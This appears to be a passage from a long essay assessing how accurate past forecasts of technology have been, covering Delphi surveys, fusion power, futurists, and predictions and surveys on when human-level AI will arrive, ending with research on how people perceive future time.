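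Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, made the opposite recommendation, concluding that panels made up only of experts would be more reliable. They based this on Japan's 1992 survey, whose respondents included specialists and people who knew less about the subject. But the survey was only five years old and most of its topics were not yet due, so they can hardly have meant that the experts' dates had proved more accurate. Tichy's comparison has a related weakness, because it shows that the top experts were more hopeful than their colleagues but lacks the outcomes needed to tell who was right.

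Older evidence suggests that expertise makes little difference to accuracy. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was unrelated to it. Predictions of no change were about as accurate as predictions of change, which is evidence against the idea that forecasters simply expect too much change. If they did, predictions of no change should have been right more often.

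### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely in the last third of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight technologists and futurists to rate every item. The raters judged fewer than half to be good and timely forecasts, and more than half of the innovations had not occurred by the end of the century. A later review on the website of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) found his method reasonable.

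Albright sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in each of the other fields.

Kay (1998), in *the future is not what it used to be*, argued that anyone in 1966 who extrapolated the recent pace of change in materials, transport, medicine and daily life would have expected far more than happened. They would have expected too little only in electronics. He noted that nobody mines the oceans or lives in undersea colonies, and he thought automated grocery stores were feasible but unwanted.

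Albright drew a more hopeful lesson, that forecasters should look for sustained trends in the underlying technologies, especially where falling costs bring in more users and inventors, who then lower the costs further. But Kay's imagined forecaster of 1966 was also extending trends, such as the 60-year rise in aircraft speeds. Albright's advice works only if forecasters can tell beforehand which trends will last, and it was much easier to pick out computing in 2002 than in 1967.

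Kahn and Wiener's list is also a poor test of whether forecasters tend to expect technology too early or too late. They predicted that innovations would happen by 2000, so one that arrived in 1970 counts as a success, just like one that arrived in 1999. A prediction fails only if the innovation comes late or not at all. Forecasts of this form can't show that someone overestimated the distance, and a reader who sees only the failures will naturally conclude that forecasters are too optimistic.

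The list does show overconfidence. If "very likely" meant an 80% chance, about 80 of the 100 forecasts should have come true, but fewer than half did.

Military forecasters seem to have done better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts assess predictions that several authors made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020. They called the accuracy "respectably high". They published two years before the target date, so a few predictions still had time to come true. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were more accurate than those about technologies with physical effects, much as in Albright's results. Kott and Perconti admit that assessments by different teams are hard to compare because each team uses its own method, so the difference between their "respectably high" and Albright's "less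 than half" may partly reflect how strict the judges were.

*The manifold problems of technology forecasting* agrees with the general impression that technology forecasts are far too optimistic, but cites wireless telephones and computers as exceptions. Youtie, Shapira and colleagues (2007), in *A brief history of the future of manufacturing*, reviewed five decades of American manufacturing forecasts, which included errors in both directions. Systems meant to integrate factories in the 1980s fell short of expectations, while the internet spread through industry in the 1990s much faster than forecasters had expected.

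### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Assessments of predictions by people who write about the future for a living have ranged from favorable to harsh. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score old predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb marked each prediction correct, incorrect or unclear. Excluding the unclear ones, Asimov and Clarke were right slightly less than half the time and Heinlein about a quarter of the time.

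Karnofsky discussed the results in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, in response to people who say that long-range prediction is hopeless and that nobody should therefore act on a forecast decades ahead. By that standard, getting nearly half of a long list of specific claims right is quite good.

The programmer Dan Luu judged forecasts to be far less accurate. To avoid choosing the forecasters himself, he took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and graded those whose predictions were old enough to judge. He scored Patrick Dixon at 10%, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and Michio Kaku at 3%. Several others had made predictions too vague to score.

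Kurzweil's accuracy score depends heavily on who is judging. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis credited him with 86% accuracy, counting 115 of 147 predictions as correct and another 12 as off by only a year or two. Diamandis cited a list of predictions on Wikipedia. Luu assessed the same list, as it stood when Diamandis wrote, and put the accuracy at 7%.

A percentage of correct predictions is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Luu gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, and explains that Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims and makes very conservative predictions. Anyone can score 100% by predicting only near-certain events. Asimov's score of about 44% could therefore be more or less impressive than Caplan's, and Karnofsky and Luu could agree on how to grade every prediction and still disagree about whether the record is "fine".

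Luu is more useful on why the predictions failed. The weak forecasters took one big idea, such as exponential growth, and applied it to everything, while the better ones knew a subject in depth and learned from their mistakes. He warns that he chose the better ones from memory, which may have biased the comparison. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year. A person's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking as they aged. Luu found that Kurzweil's starting figure was already too high when he made the forecast. Life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

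He has since moved the date. In 2001 he put it at 2011, and by 2016 he had put it at 2029, so the predicted milestone went from 10 years away to 13.

### Fusion power

Fusion power is the best-known example of a technology whose predicted arrival keeps moving back; according to an old joke, it is 30 years away and always will be. A fusion plant would get its energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, who presided over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy. He was wrong, though by how much depends on what counts as success.

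| Test | When scientists met it | Duration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A machine releases more than a megawatt of controlled fusion power (JET, in England) | 1991 | 1.8 |
| A reaction gives off more energy than the laser light delivered to its target (National Ignition Facility, in California) | 2022 | about 3.4 |
| A plant sells fusion electricity | not by 2026 | above 3.5 |

Bhabha underestimated the time needed by every one of these tests. The mildest test fits his words best, and the last is what most people have in mind when they tell the joke.

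Fusion researchers can reasonably answer the joke by pointing out that many of the early dates depended on funding. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration drew up a plan with five possible budgets. The largest was expected to lead to a demonstration power plant in 1990, and the second smallest to one in 2005. On the smallest, which kept spending roughly level, the planners thought a plant might never be built. In 1980 Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by about the end of the century, but it never approved enough money to meet that goal. After a few well-funded years, American spending on fusion fell below even the planners' smallest budget. On this view, the forecast of a plant by 1990 remains untested because Congress never provided the funding it assumed.

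The reply is fair to the planners of 1976, but it is less useful to someone who used their dates to predict when fusion would arrive, because that person also had to predict what Congress would do. Anyone who took 1990 as the likely date was assuming 15 consecutive years of generous budgets. Bhabha's 20-year forecast did not specify a budget.

Funding shortfalls explain only part of the delay in fusion. The engineering of ITER, an international experimental reactor in the south of France, has also taken much longer than its members expected. The project has had government backing since they signed an agreement in 2006, when they planned to start the reactor in 2016. They later moved the date to 2025, and in 2024 they announced that research operation would begin in 2034. If they meet that date, a start forecast to take ten years will have taken 28, a duration ratio of 2.8, even though the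 members kept paying for cost overruns.

A forecaster who never changes her estimate of the time left until a far-off milestone will underestimate it for decades and then overestimate it near the end. Suppose a physicist says every year from 1955 onwards that the first commercial fusion plant is 20 years away, and the plant opens in 2045. Her 1955 forecast has a duration ratio (actual time divided by predicted time) of 4.5. Her 2025 forecast is exactly right, and her 2040 forecast has a ratio of 0.25 because the plant is only five years away. Anyone who checks her record before 2045 will see only the underestimates, so forecasters of a milestone that hasn't been reached may look more prone to underestimating than they turn out to be.

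### Whether it happened and how late it was

Nearly all of these scores measure only whether something had happened by a certain date. That makes them a poor way to tell whether people underestimate how far off milestones are, which requires knowing by how many years the forecasts missed and in which direction.

Suppose two groups each forecast in 1970 that ten innovations will arrive by 2000, and five of each group's innovations arrive on time. The first group's other five arrive in 2003, and the second group's in 2060. Both groups score 50% in 2000, although the late items have a duration ratio of 1.1 in the first group and 3 in the second.

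A forecast can count as a success even if the technology arrives late. If someone in 1992 expected a technology by 2000 and it arrived in 2008, it took twice as long as forecast. But the Japanese panels checked whether technologies had arrived by the end of 2009, so they would have included it in the 70% that had. The 70% figure alone doesn't show whether any of the successes were on time, although some technologies did arrive earlier than the panels forecast.

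In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) compared nine features of published forecasts and found that only the method and the forecast horizon clearly affected accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts and those based on quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend to data, were more accurate. Expert judgement had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters overestimated the time an event would take about as often as they underestimated it.

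That is the most direct evidence here against a general tendency to underestimate how far off milestones are, and it is hard to reconcile with the British survey. The forecasts may have been of different kinds. Brandes studied experts taking part in a funded government programme, while Fye and colleagues drew on a wide range of sources, including trend lines on which nobody's career depended. Counts of early and late errors also depend on how the scorer handles events that had not yet happened at the time of scoring (censoring).

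The Japanese surveys could do much to settle the question, because they give the experts' median forecast year for each of thousands of topics. Even without knowing exactly when a technology arrived, a scorer can tell whether a forecast of 2003 was too early or too late by checking whether the technology existed in 2003.

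## How have forecasts of human-level AI turned out?

Researchers have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the field began in the 1950s. The field's founders made the most famous predictions, which were decades too early. Those predictions are a biased sample, because people are more likely to remember confident claims that failed than cautious ones that held up. Surveys of ordinary AI researchers show more mixed results, and in recent years AI systems have passed several difficult tests sooner than most forecasters expected.

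Almost every forecaster defines human-level AI a little differently, and the differences can move a date by decades.

### What the founders predicted

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". He had written the lecture with Allen Newell, and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. The two men made four predictions for the next ten years:

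- A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, after 40 years instead of ten, so the duration ratio is 4.
- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for about sixty years. If that counts, the ratio is 3.9, but people had stated the conjecture and the program found only the proof.
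- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon mentioned that a machine in Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge found the results interesting. Whether this prediction came true on time depends on which critics one asks.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about programs. This didn't happen, although many psychologists did start to describe the mind as processing information.

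None of these milestones is human-level AI. Simon also expected machines to handle the whole range of problems that people apply their minds to, but at first he gave no date beyond a "visible future". In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation*, he wrote that within twenty years, by 1985, machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. No machine could do all that work in 2026, so the ratio is already above 3.

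Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in a 1967 textbook that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, a prediction that is hard to score. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as making the much bolder prediction that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being and be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. Taking the middle of that range, the duration ratio passed 10 in the mid-2020s, and no single machine can yet do all of those things.

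Simon never accepted that he had been wrong. In an email exchange reproduced in *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), a computer scientist asked him for a reference to the chess prediction. Simon replied that all four of his predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again, adding that some people never seem to learn. He offered no further defence in the email, but he may have cared less about the dates than about computers eventually doing some of what he had predicted.

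The founders could point to real results. By 1957, separate programs had proved mathematical theorems, played a fair game of checkers, and designed small electric motors, though Simon warned his audience that such examples were still very few. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which hoped for major advances from one summer's work, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, although it proved wildly inaccurate. The leading experts wrote it, while Hubert Dreyfus, the critic who came closer to the truth, was a philosopher.

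Many of their colleagues were more cautious. MIRI cites a survey, published by Donald Michie in 1973, in which he asked computer scientists when machines would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. The most common answer was "More than 50 years". Few people would say that a computer had matched an adult in every area of intelligence by 2023, when those fifty years ended. MIRI considers Michie's sample more representative than those of most later surveys. These researchers answered within a few years of Minsky's interview, so the early field as a whole was less prone to underestimate the distance than its famous members were. But "more than 50 years" is an easy forecast to get right because it has no upper limit.

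### Ninety-five predictions

To avoid cherry-picking forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected these by searching the literature back to 1950. Of the 257, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

The forecasts gave dates in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint. If they gave a year by which AI had a 50% chance of arriving, he used that year, and for a group of experts he used the median year. If a forecast was only for partial AI, or for AI far beyond human ability, he used its date unchanged.

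These rules require some guesswork. Suppose a professor wrote in 1980 that machines would think "within forty years". If that means a range from 1980 to 2020, the rules give the midpoint, 2000, but if it means a deadline, they give 2020. Armstrong read extracts from the original papers to decide such cases. He also published his data and invited readers to choose their own dates.

Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years. The most common forecast was about twenty years, with 34 of the 95 predictions putting human-level AI between 16 and 25 years after they were made. One explanation is that twenty years is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but far enough away that nobody will prove them wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the cluster weak evidence that experts prefer that range.

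Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. They counted 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) that put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. They inferred that the two groups were probably reasoning in much the same way. In 2016, Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, reported that the comparison came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used to separate experts from non-experts recorded how each prediction was justified, for example by an appeal to expert authority. Their figures therefore can't be used to judge whether experts predict differently from other people. The error doesn't affect the clustering of predictions as a whole, which doesn't depend on who was an expert.

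They also found that 15 predictions had already failed, and that these had forecast much the same spread of waiting times as the rest. This is a reason to distrust the newer predictions, but a fairly weak one, because human-level AI did not exist in 2012 and any prediction settled by then was bound to be an underestimate. The other 80 predictions were censored, meaning that their outcomes were not yet known.

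The database probably also contains too many optimists. MIRI points out that someone who thinks AI is imminent has more reason to announce it than someone who thinks it is a century away.

### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

Some forecasters have a personal reason to want an early date. If a superhuman AI could work out how to copy a human mind into a computer, anyone who lived long enough to see it might never have to die. Enthusiasts call the arrival of such an AI the singularity, because they cannot imagine what would follow.

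Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her colleagues expected mind uploading to arrive near the end of their lives. For a talk in 1993, she listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted it and compared their predicted dates with the years in which they would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two dates matched for each person. Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data.

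In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, turned the observation into a law that most favourable predictions about future technology will fall within the forecaster's lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had seen the same hope in forecasts of other technologies. Kelly gathered all the predictions of the singularity he could find, and in half of them the forecaster would live to see it if they lived to 100.

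This is poor support for a law about most predictions, because half isn't most and Kelly's assumption about lifespans is generous. If a 45-year-old is assumed to live to 100, any forecast of up to 55 years counts in favour of the law, whatever the reason for the forecast.

Armstrong and Sotala tested a stricter version, in which people predict that AI will arrive around the time they expect to die. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, so they rejected this version. Their result doesn't rule out Kelly's looser law, which still covers a 30-year-old who expects AI to arrive when they are 50, even though that prediction fails the stricter test.

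The habit of saying "twenty years" could produce the same pattern without any fear of death. Suppose two researchers, aged 60 and 30, both predict in 2000 that AI is 25 years away. The 60-year-old has named a year near the end of his life, and the 30-year-old has named one in the middle of her career. Both will seem to expect AI within their lifetimes, but only because they gave a popular answer.

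Kelly also suggests that people find it hard to imagine the world after they die, so they place whatever they can imagine within their own lives. That would affect forecasts of any technology, whether or not it offered immortality, but he says he hasn't checked many other predictions.

### The surveys since 2016

Surveys reduce self-selection among forecasters, because the organisers choose whom to ask. AI Impacts has run the largest series. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition, which AI Impacts sent out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The questions hardly changed between the first three editions, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so readers can compare the forecast dates from those editions.

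The main question is when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. The table gives the year by which the researchers' combined forecast puts the chance of this at 50%. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, lists the dates from all four editions.

| Survey | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
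| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

Between the first and last surveys, the expected wait fell by 27 years. Eight of those years had passed in the meantime, and the other 19 reflect a real change of view. The two are easy to confuse. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* describes the expected wait as about eight years shorter than in 2016, but six of those years had passed, and the predicted date had moved only two years earlier.

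The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, which probably explains much of it.

If human-level AI arrives in 2042, as researchers forecast in 2024, the 2016 survey will have overestimated the wait, the opposite of Simon's mistake. The survey forecast 45 years, and the actual wait would be 26, a duration ratio of about 0.6. If the 2016 forecast is right instead, the ratio for the 2024 forecast will be about 2. Nobody can yet check whether the newer forecast corrects an error or introduces one.

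A survey from 2019 shows that opinion has not always moved towards earlier dates. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked 296 researchers about a slightly easier milestone, at which machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. Zhang's team also repeated the original question to people who had answered it in 2016, and matched 49 pairs of answers. This group's 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, though with so few people that could be chance.

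Over the same three years, researchers' expectations for some narrower milestones moved the other way. In 2016 they predicted that an AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller in 2059, and in 2019 they predicted 2034. Yet they did not move their forecast for human-level AI any earlier. They may have decided that writing a bestseller requires less general intelligence than they had assumed, or they may never have based their forecast for human-level AI on the milestones before it.

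### How the question changes the answer

Small changes in wording have a large effect. Zhang and colleagues gave half the choice to the respondent and fixed the other half themselves. One version of the question names a probability and asks for a number of years:

"In how many years do you expect a 50% chance of human-level AI?"

The other names a number of years and asks for a probability:

"What is the chance of human-level AI within 20 years?"

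After accounting for other differences between respondents, Zhang and colleagues found that people asked to name years gave timelines 57% shorter than people asked to name probabilities. If asking for probabilities led to an estimate of 50 years, asking for years would lead to about 21. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both questions. The AI Impacts dates combine answers to both, so the published year falls between two quite different estimates.

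Asking about jobs instead of tasks makes an even larger difference. When AI Impacts asked when all occupations would be fully automatable, researchers said 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023, and 2098 in December 2024. The last date is 56 years later than the date the same researchers gave for machines doing every task. It is hard to see how both could be right, because an occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't fully understand the gap, though the definitions and how the questions were asked probably contribute.

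One possible explanation is that the word "occupation" makes people think of licences, trade unions and customers who want a human doctor, even though the question is about what is feasible. Another is that people rarely imagine "every task" in full. A researcher asked about tasks may think of writing code and reading X-rays, and may remember midwives and roofers only when asked about occupations.

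If human-level AI arrives in 2060, the researchers surveyed in December 2024 will have underestimated the distance judging by their answer about tasks (a duration ratio of 2), but overestimated it judging by their answer about occupations (a ratio of about 0.5). The same people gave both answers in the same questionnaire, so a critic could quote either figure.

The choice of respondents can also bias a survey in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may attract too many optimists about the field. This is clearest in the older surveys that MIRI lists, some of which were conducted at conferences about human-level AI. At one such conference in 2011, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050, about a decade earlier than in the AI Impacts survey five years later.

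The latest AI Impacts survey may have the reverse problem. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in six leading venues in 2023, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio reports that they probably reached too few people at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less. These people may expect faster progress than academics do, but they also have money and reputations at stake, so including more of them might not make the forecast date more accurate.

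Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. In the 2019 survey, those who took their first degree in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those who had studied in North America. A survey with a larger share of respondents educated in Asia would have reported an earlier date, even if no individual forecast had changed.

### Tests that AI passed early

Nobody can yet judge the accuracy of the surveys on human-level AI, but AI has reached some of the narrower milestones, and forecasters have often overestimated how far off these were.

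In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on long-term risks. The participants included specialists in AI and other fields, and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions of world events. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters' median answer was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had reached a gold-medal score.

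The event took three years. The specialists had forecast eight years, a duration ratio of about 0.4, and the superforecasters had forecast 13, a ratio of about 0.2. A miss as large as the superforecasters' in the other direction would be an event forecast for 2025 that arrived around 2035. The specialists' knowledge of the field seems to have helped, but one question is not enough to conclude that AI specialists are generally better forecasters.

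The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. In 2026 it said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert still dated AGI to 2050 and the median superforecaster to 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, which required AI to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

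Portfolio reports that these experts expected more progress than the public did on 71% of the panel's questions. For instance, the experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public said 10%. The heads of the leading AI companies expected considerably more progress than either group.

Progress in mathematics has been particularly fast. The research group Epoch AI commissioned a set of hard problems called FrontierMath. Those in its top level, Tier 4, are at the edge of what professional mathematicians can solve. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

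Those two scores come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, Epoch replaced the original 50 Tier 4 problems with a corrected set of 43. Correct answers would have been marked wrong wherever the answer key was wrong, so 5% probably slightly understates what the best system of 2025 could do. But the corrections can explain only a small part of the rise.

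The rise alone doesn't show that anyone made a bad forecast, because we also need to know what people predicted beforehand. For 2025, we have a record of such predictions. The forecasting site AI Digest invited people to predict that year's benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* introduces a review of the answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue growth and too high on public attention to AI.

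This is some evidence against the claim in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. But the respondents follow AI closely, and they were forecasting only one year ahead with access to recent scores. In 2022, someone predicting the mathematics gold had to guess at several years of progress from systems that still struggled with school algebra. Forecasters can be accurate about the next year and far too pessimistic about the next ten, because a small error in the estimated annual rate of improvement compounds.

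### AI 2027 and its authors

*AI 2027* is a useful test of the expectation that AI would advance very fast, because it predicted in unusual detail how far AI would have come by particular dates. After 2025 ended, its authors compared these predictions with what had happened and concluded that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later revised the figure to nearer 75%.

A pace converts easily into a delay. If the scenario allows two years for a stretch of progress and AI covers it at 65% of the expected speed, the stretch takes

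2 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 3.1 years

At 75% of the predicted pace, two years of predicted progress takes about 2.7 years. Progress therefore takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted at a 65% pace, and about 1.3 times as long at 75%. The scenario underestimated the distance during the first year, but by much less than Simon or Minsky did. Most people who called the scenario absurd in 2025 would have predicted a pace well below 65%, so they may have been further from the truth than the scenario was.

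This percentage is uncertain because the forecasters graded their own work, and because it depends on which predictions are counted and how much weight each one gets. The scenario also has progress speeding up in 2027, because AI systems take over much of the research that produces better AI. That acceleration could make up for the slow start, but if it doesn't happen, an estimate of the delay based on the pace in 2025 will be far too short.

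The authors' own dates moved in both directions. By January 2026 Eli Lifland's median for AGI had slipped to 2035, but later that year the authors moved their forecasts earlier again. Because these forecasts are uncertain by decades, changes of a few years would have been weak evidence for a critic in January who said the goal kept receding, or for a supporter that summer who said the doubters were catching up with the original forecast.

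Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, shows how wide that uncertainty is. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. If AGI arrives in 2044, it will be ten years later than his median but still within the range he thought likely.

His main argument for an early date is that AI systems already have enough knowledge for most office work and fail because they get confused, make things up and lose track of long jobs. He thinks those weaknesses are shrinking exponentially, citing measurements of the length of task AI can complete. Progress would be faster still if AI began to improve itself, though he says nobody knows how much faster, since a huge supply of artificial researchers might not have enough computers to run their experiments. But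 AI may be much harder to improve near the top of the human range than near the bottom, because there is less training data at that level, or it may need a kind of lasting memory that current systems lack.

Alexander also separates the arrival of AGI from its use. He gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI doing half of them. The personal computer took about twenty years to spread through most workplaces where it was useful. Someone who hears "AGI by 2034" and expects most office jobs to be gone in 2035 is therefore underestimating a delay that Alexander allows for.

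### Why passing a test doesn't settle the matter

Set side by side, the forecasts that can be scored err in both directions.

| Forecast | Milestone | Forecast time | Actual time | Duration ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Computer beats the world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Simon, 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 20 years | more than 61 years | above 3 |
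| Computer chess participants, 1989 | Computer beats the world chess champion | more than 8 years, for 28 of 43 people | 8 years | below 1 for those 28 |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | AI wins olympiad gold | 8 years | 3 years | about 0.4 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | AI wins olympiad gold | 13 years | 3 years | about 0.2 |
| Authors of *AI 2027*, 2025 | One year of progress in the scenario | 1 year | 1.3 to 1.5 years | 1.3 to 1.5 |

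The underestimates mostly come from founders and enthusiasts, and the overestimates from people who were asked about a single test when AI was within a few years of passing it. Forecasts about chess erred in both directions. In 1957 Simon and Newell greatly underestimated how long computers would take to master it, and by 1989 most of the leading experts on computer chess were overestimating the time left.

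AI keeps passing tests early, but this does not show that human-level AI will also come early. A test measures human-level AI only if passing it requires general intelligence, and chess turned out not to require it. The first-step fallacy is treating each success as proof of steady progress towards the final goal.

In his 1957 lecture, Simon called a problem well structured if someone can state it exactly and knows a method for solving it. Most of what managers do is ill structured. An executive drafting a policy on sick leave, for example, is looking for words instead of numbers and has no precise measure of success. FrontierMath problems are among the hardest that people set one another, but each has an answer that a computer can check. A clear right answer makes it much easier to build a test and to train an AI.

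This argument is somewhat weaker now than it was in 1957. A modern chatbot can draft a good sick leave policy in seconds, so AI can now do much of what Simon thought was hard. It can't yet reliably do the rest of the executive's job, such as finding out why people are taking so much sick leave, and noticing a year later that the policy has made things worse.

AI research itself is probably the most important case, because success there could speed up everything else. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 90% of the code the company added to its systems in November 2026. OpenAI's research staff were using 5.7 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. These figures come from the companies and measure how much of the work AI does. A day of an agent's work may be worth much less than a day of a good researcher's, and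 people still decide what to work on.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that in 2023 AI systems could complete research tasks that take an expert a few seconds, and that the best ones now complete tasks that take hours or days. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that they will complete projects of several months by mid-2028. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. According to the paper, AI research will probably be automated before most other work, partly because it happens on computers and has many clear measures of success. If so, automating AI research wouldn't by itself show that AI could soon do everything else, though it might make that happen much sooner.

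Researchers now disagree about whether human-level AI has already arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes an October 2026 poll by the website Cybernews of 103 people who had worked on AI papers. About 22% said that AGI, defined as a system that matches a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, already exists. Another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% said that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small and is weak evidence about the whole field. Lifland's forecast of 2035 was too late if AGI already exists, but it may well be too early if a breakthrough is still needed.

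## Why does the way to a distant goal look short to the mind?

Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky knew as much about artificial intelligence as anyone in the 1960s, yet they expected human-level AI decades too early, so ignorance of the field is unlikely to explain their error. Psychologists have studied several habits of mind that might explain such errors better. People may perceive distant years as shorter than near ones, they plan as if little will go wrong, and they may not allow time for steps they haven't listed.

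Nearly all the evidence comes from students and other volunteers thinking about their own lives over the next few days, months or years, which is very different from forecasting fusion power.

### How long the future feels

Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, showed people an interval such as "18 months" and asked them to mark how long it felt on a line from "very short" to "very long". The marked lengths grew much more slowly than the intervals. But a line with fixed ends could exaggerate this effect, because someone who has marked one year near the right-hand end has little room left to mark three years.

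Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, removed the fixed end. They gave 66 students twelve intervals, from 3 to 36 months, and had them lengthen a bar on a computer screen until it matched how long each interval felt. If the bar ran off the screen, the students could scroll along it. Their answers fitted this curve, with both times in months:

felt time = 1.05 × (calendar time)⁰·⁷²

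If the exponent were 1, an interval twice as long would feel twice as long. With an exponent of 0.72, two years feels only about 1.6 times as long as one year, and 36 months feels about six times as long as three months rather than twelve times as long.

These researchers wanted to explain impatience about money. In a 1981 experiment that Kim and Zauberman describe, people who had won $15 in a lottery wanted an extra $15 to wait three months for it, but only an extra $45 to wait a year. If they had wanted the prize to keep doubling every three months, they would have wanted an extra $225 for the year. Their answers make more sense if a year feels much less than four times as long as three months.

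Other experiments have had more mixed results. The Psychonomic Society's *How long till today's cigarette will make me ill?* describes a 2017 study in which 35 people marked intervals of 3 to 36 months on a line. On average, felt time increased linearly with calendar time. Only nine people compressed time, so that each extra month felt shorter than the last. For 12 others, each extra month felt longer, and the remaining 14 judged time in proportion.

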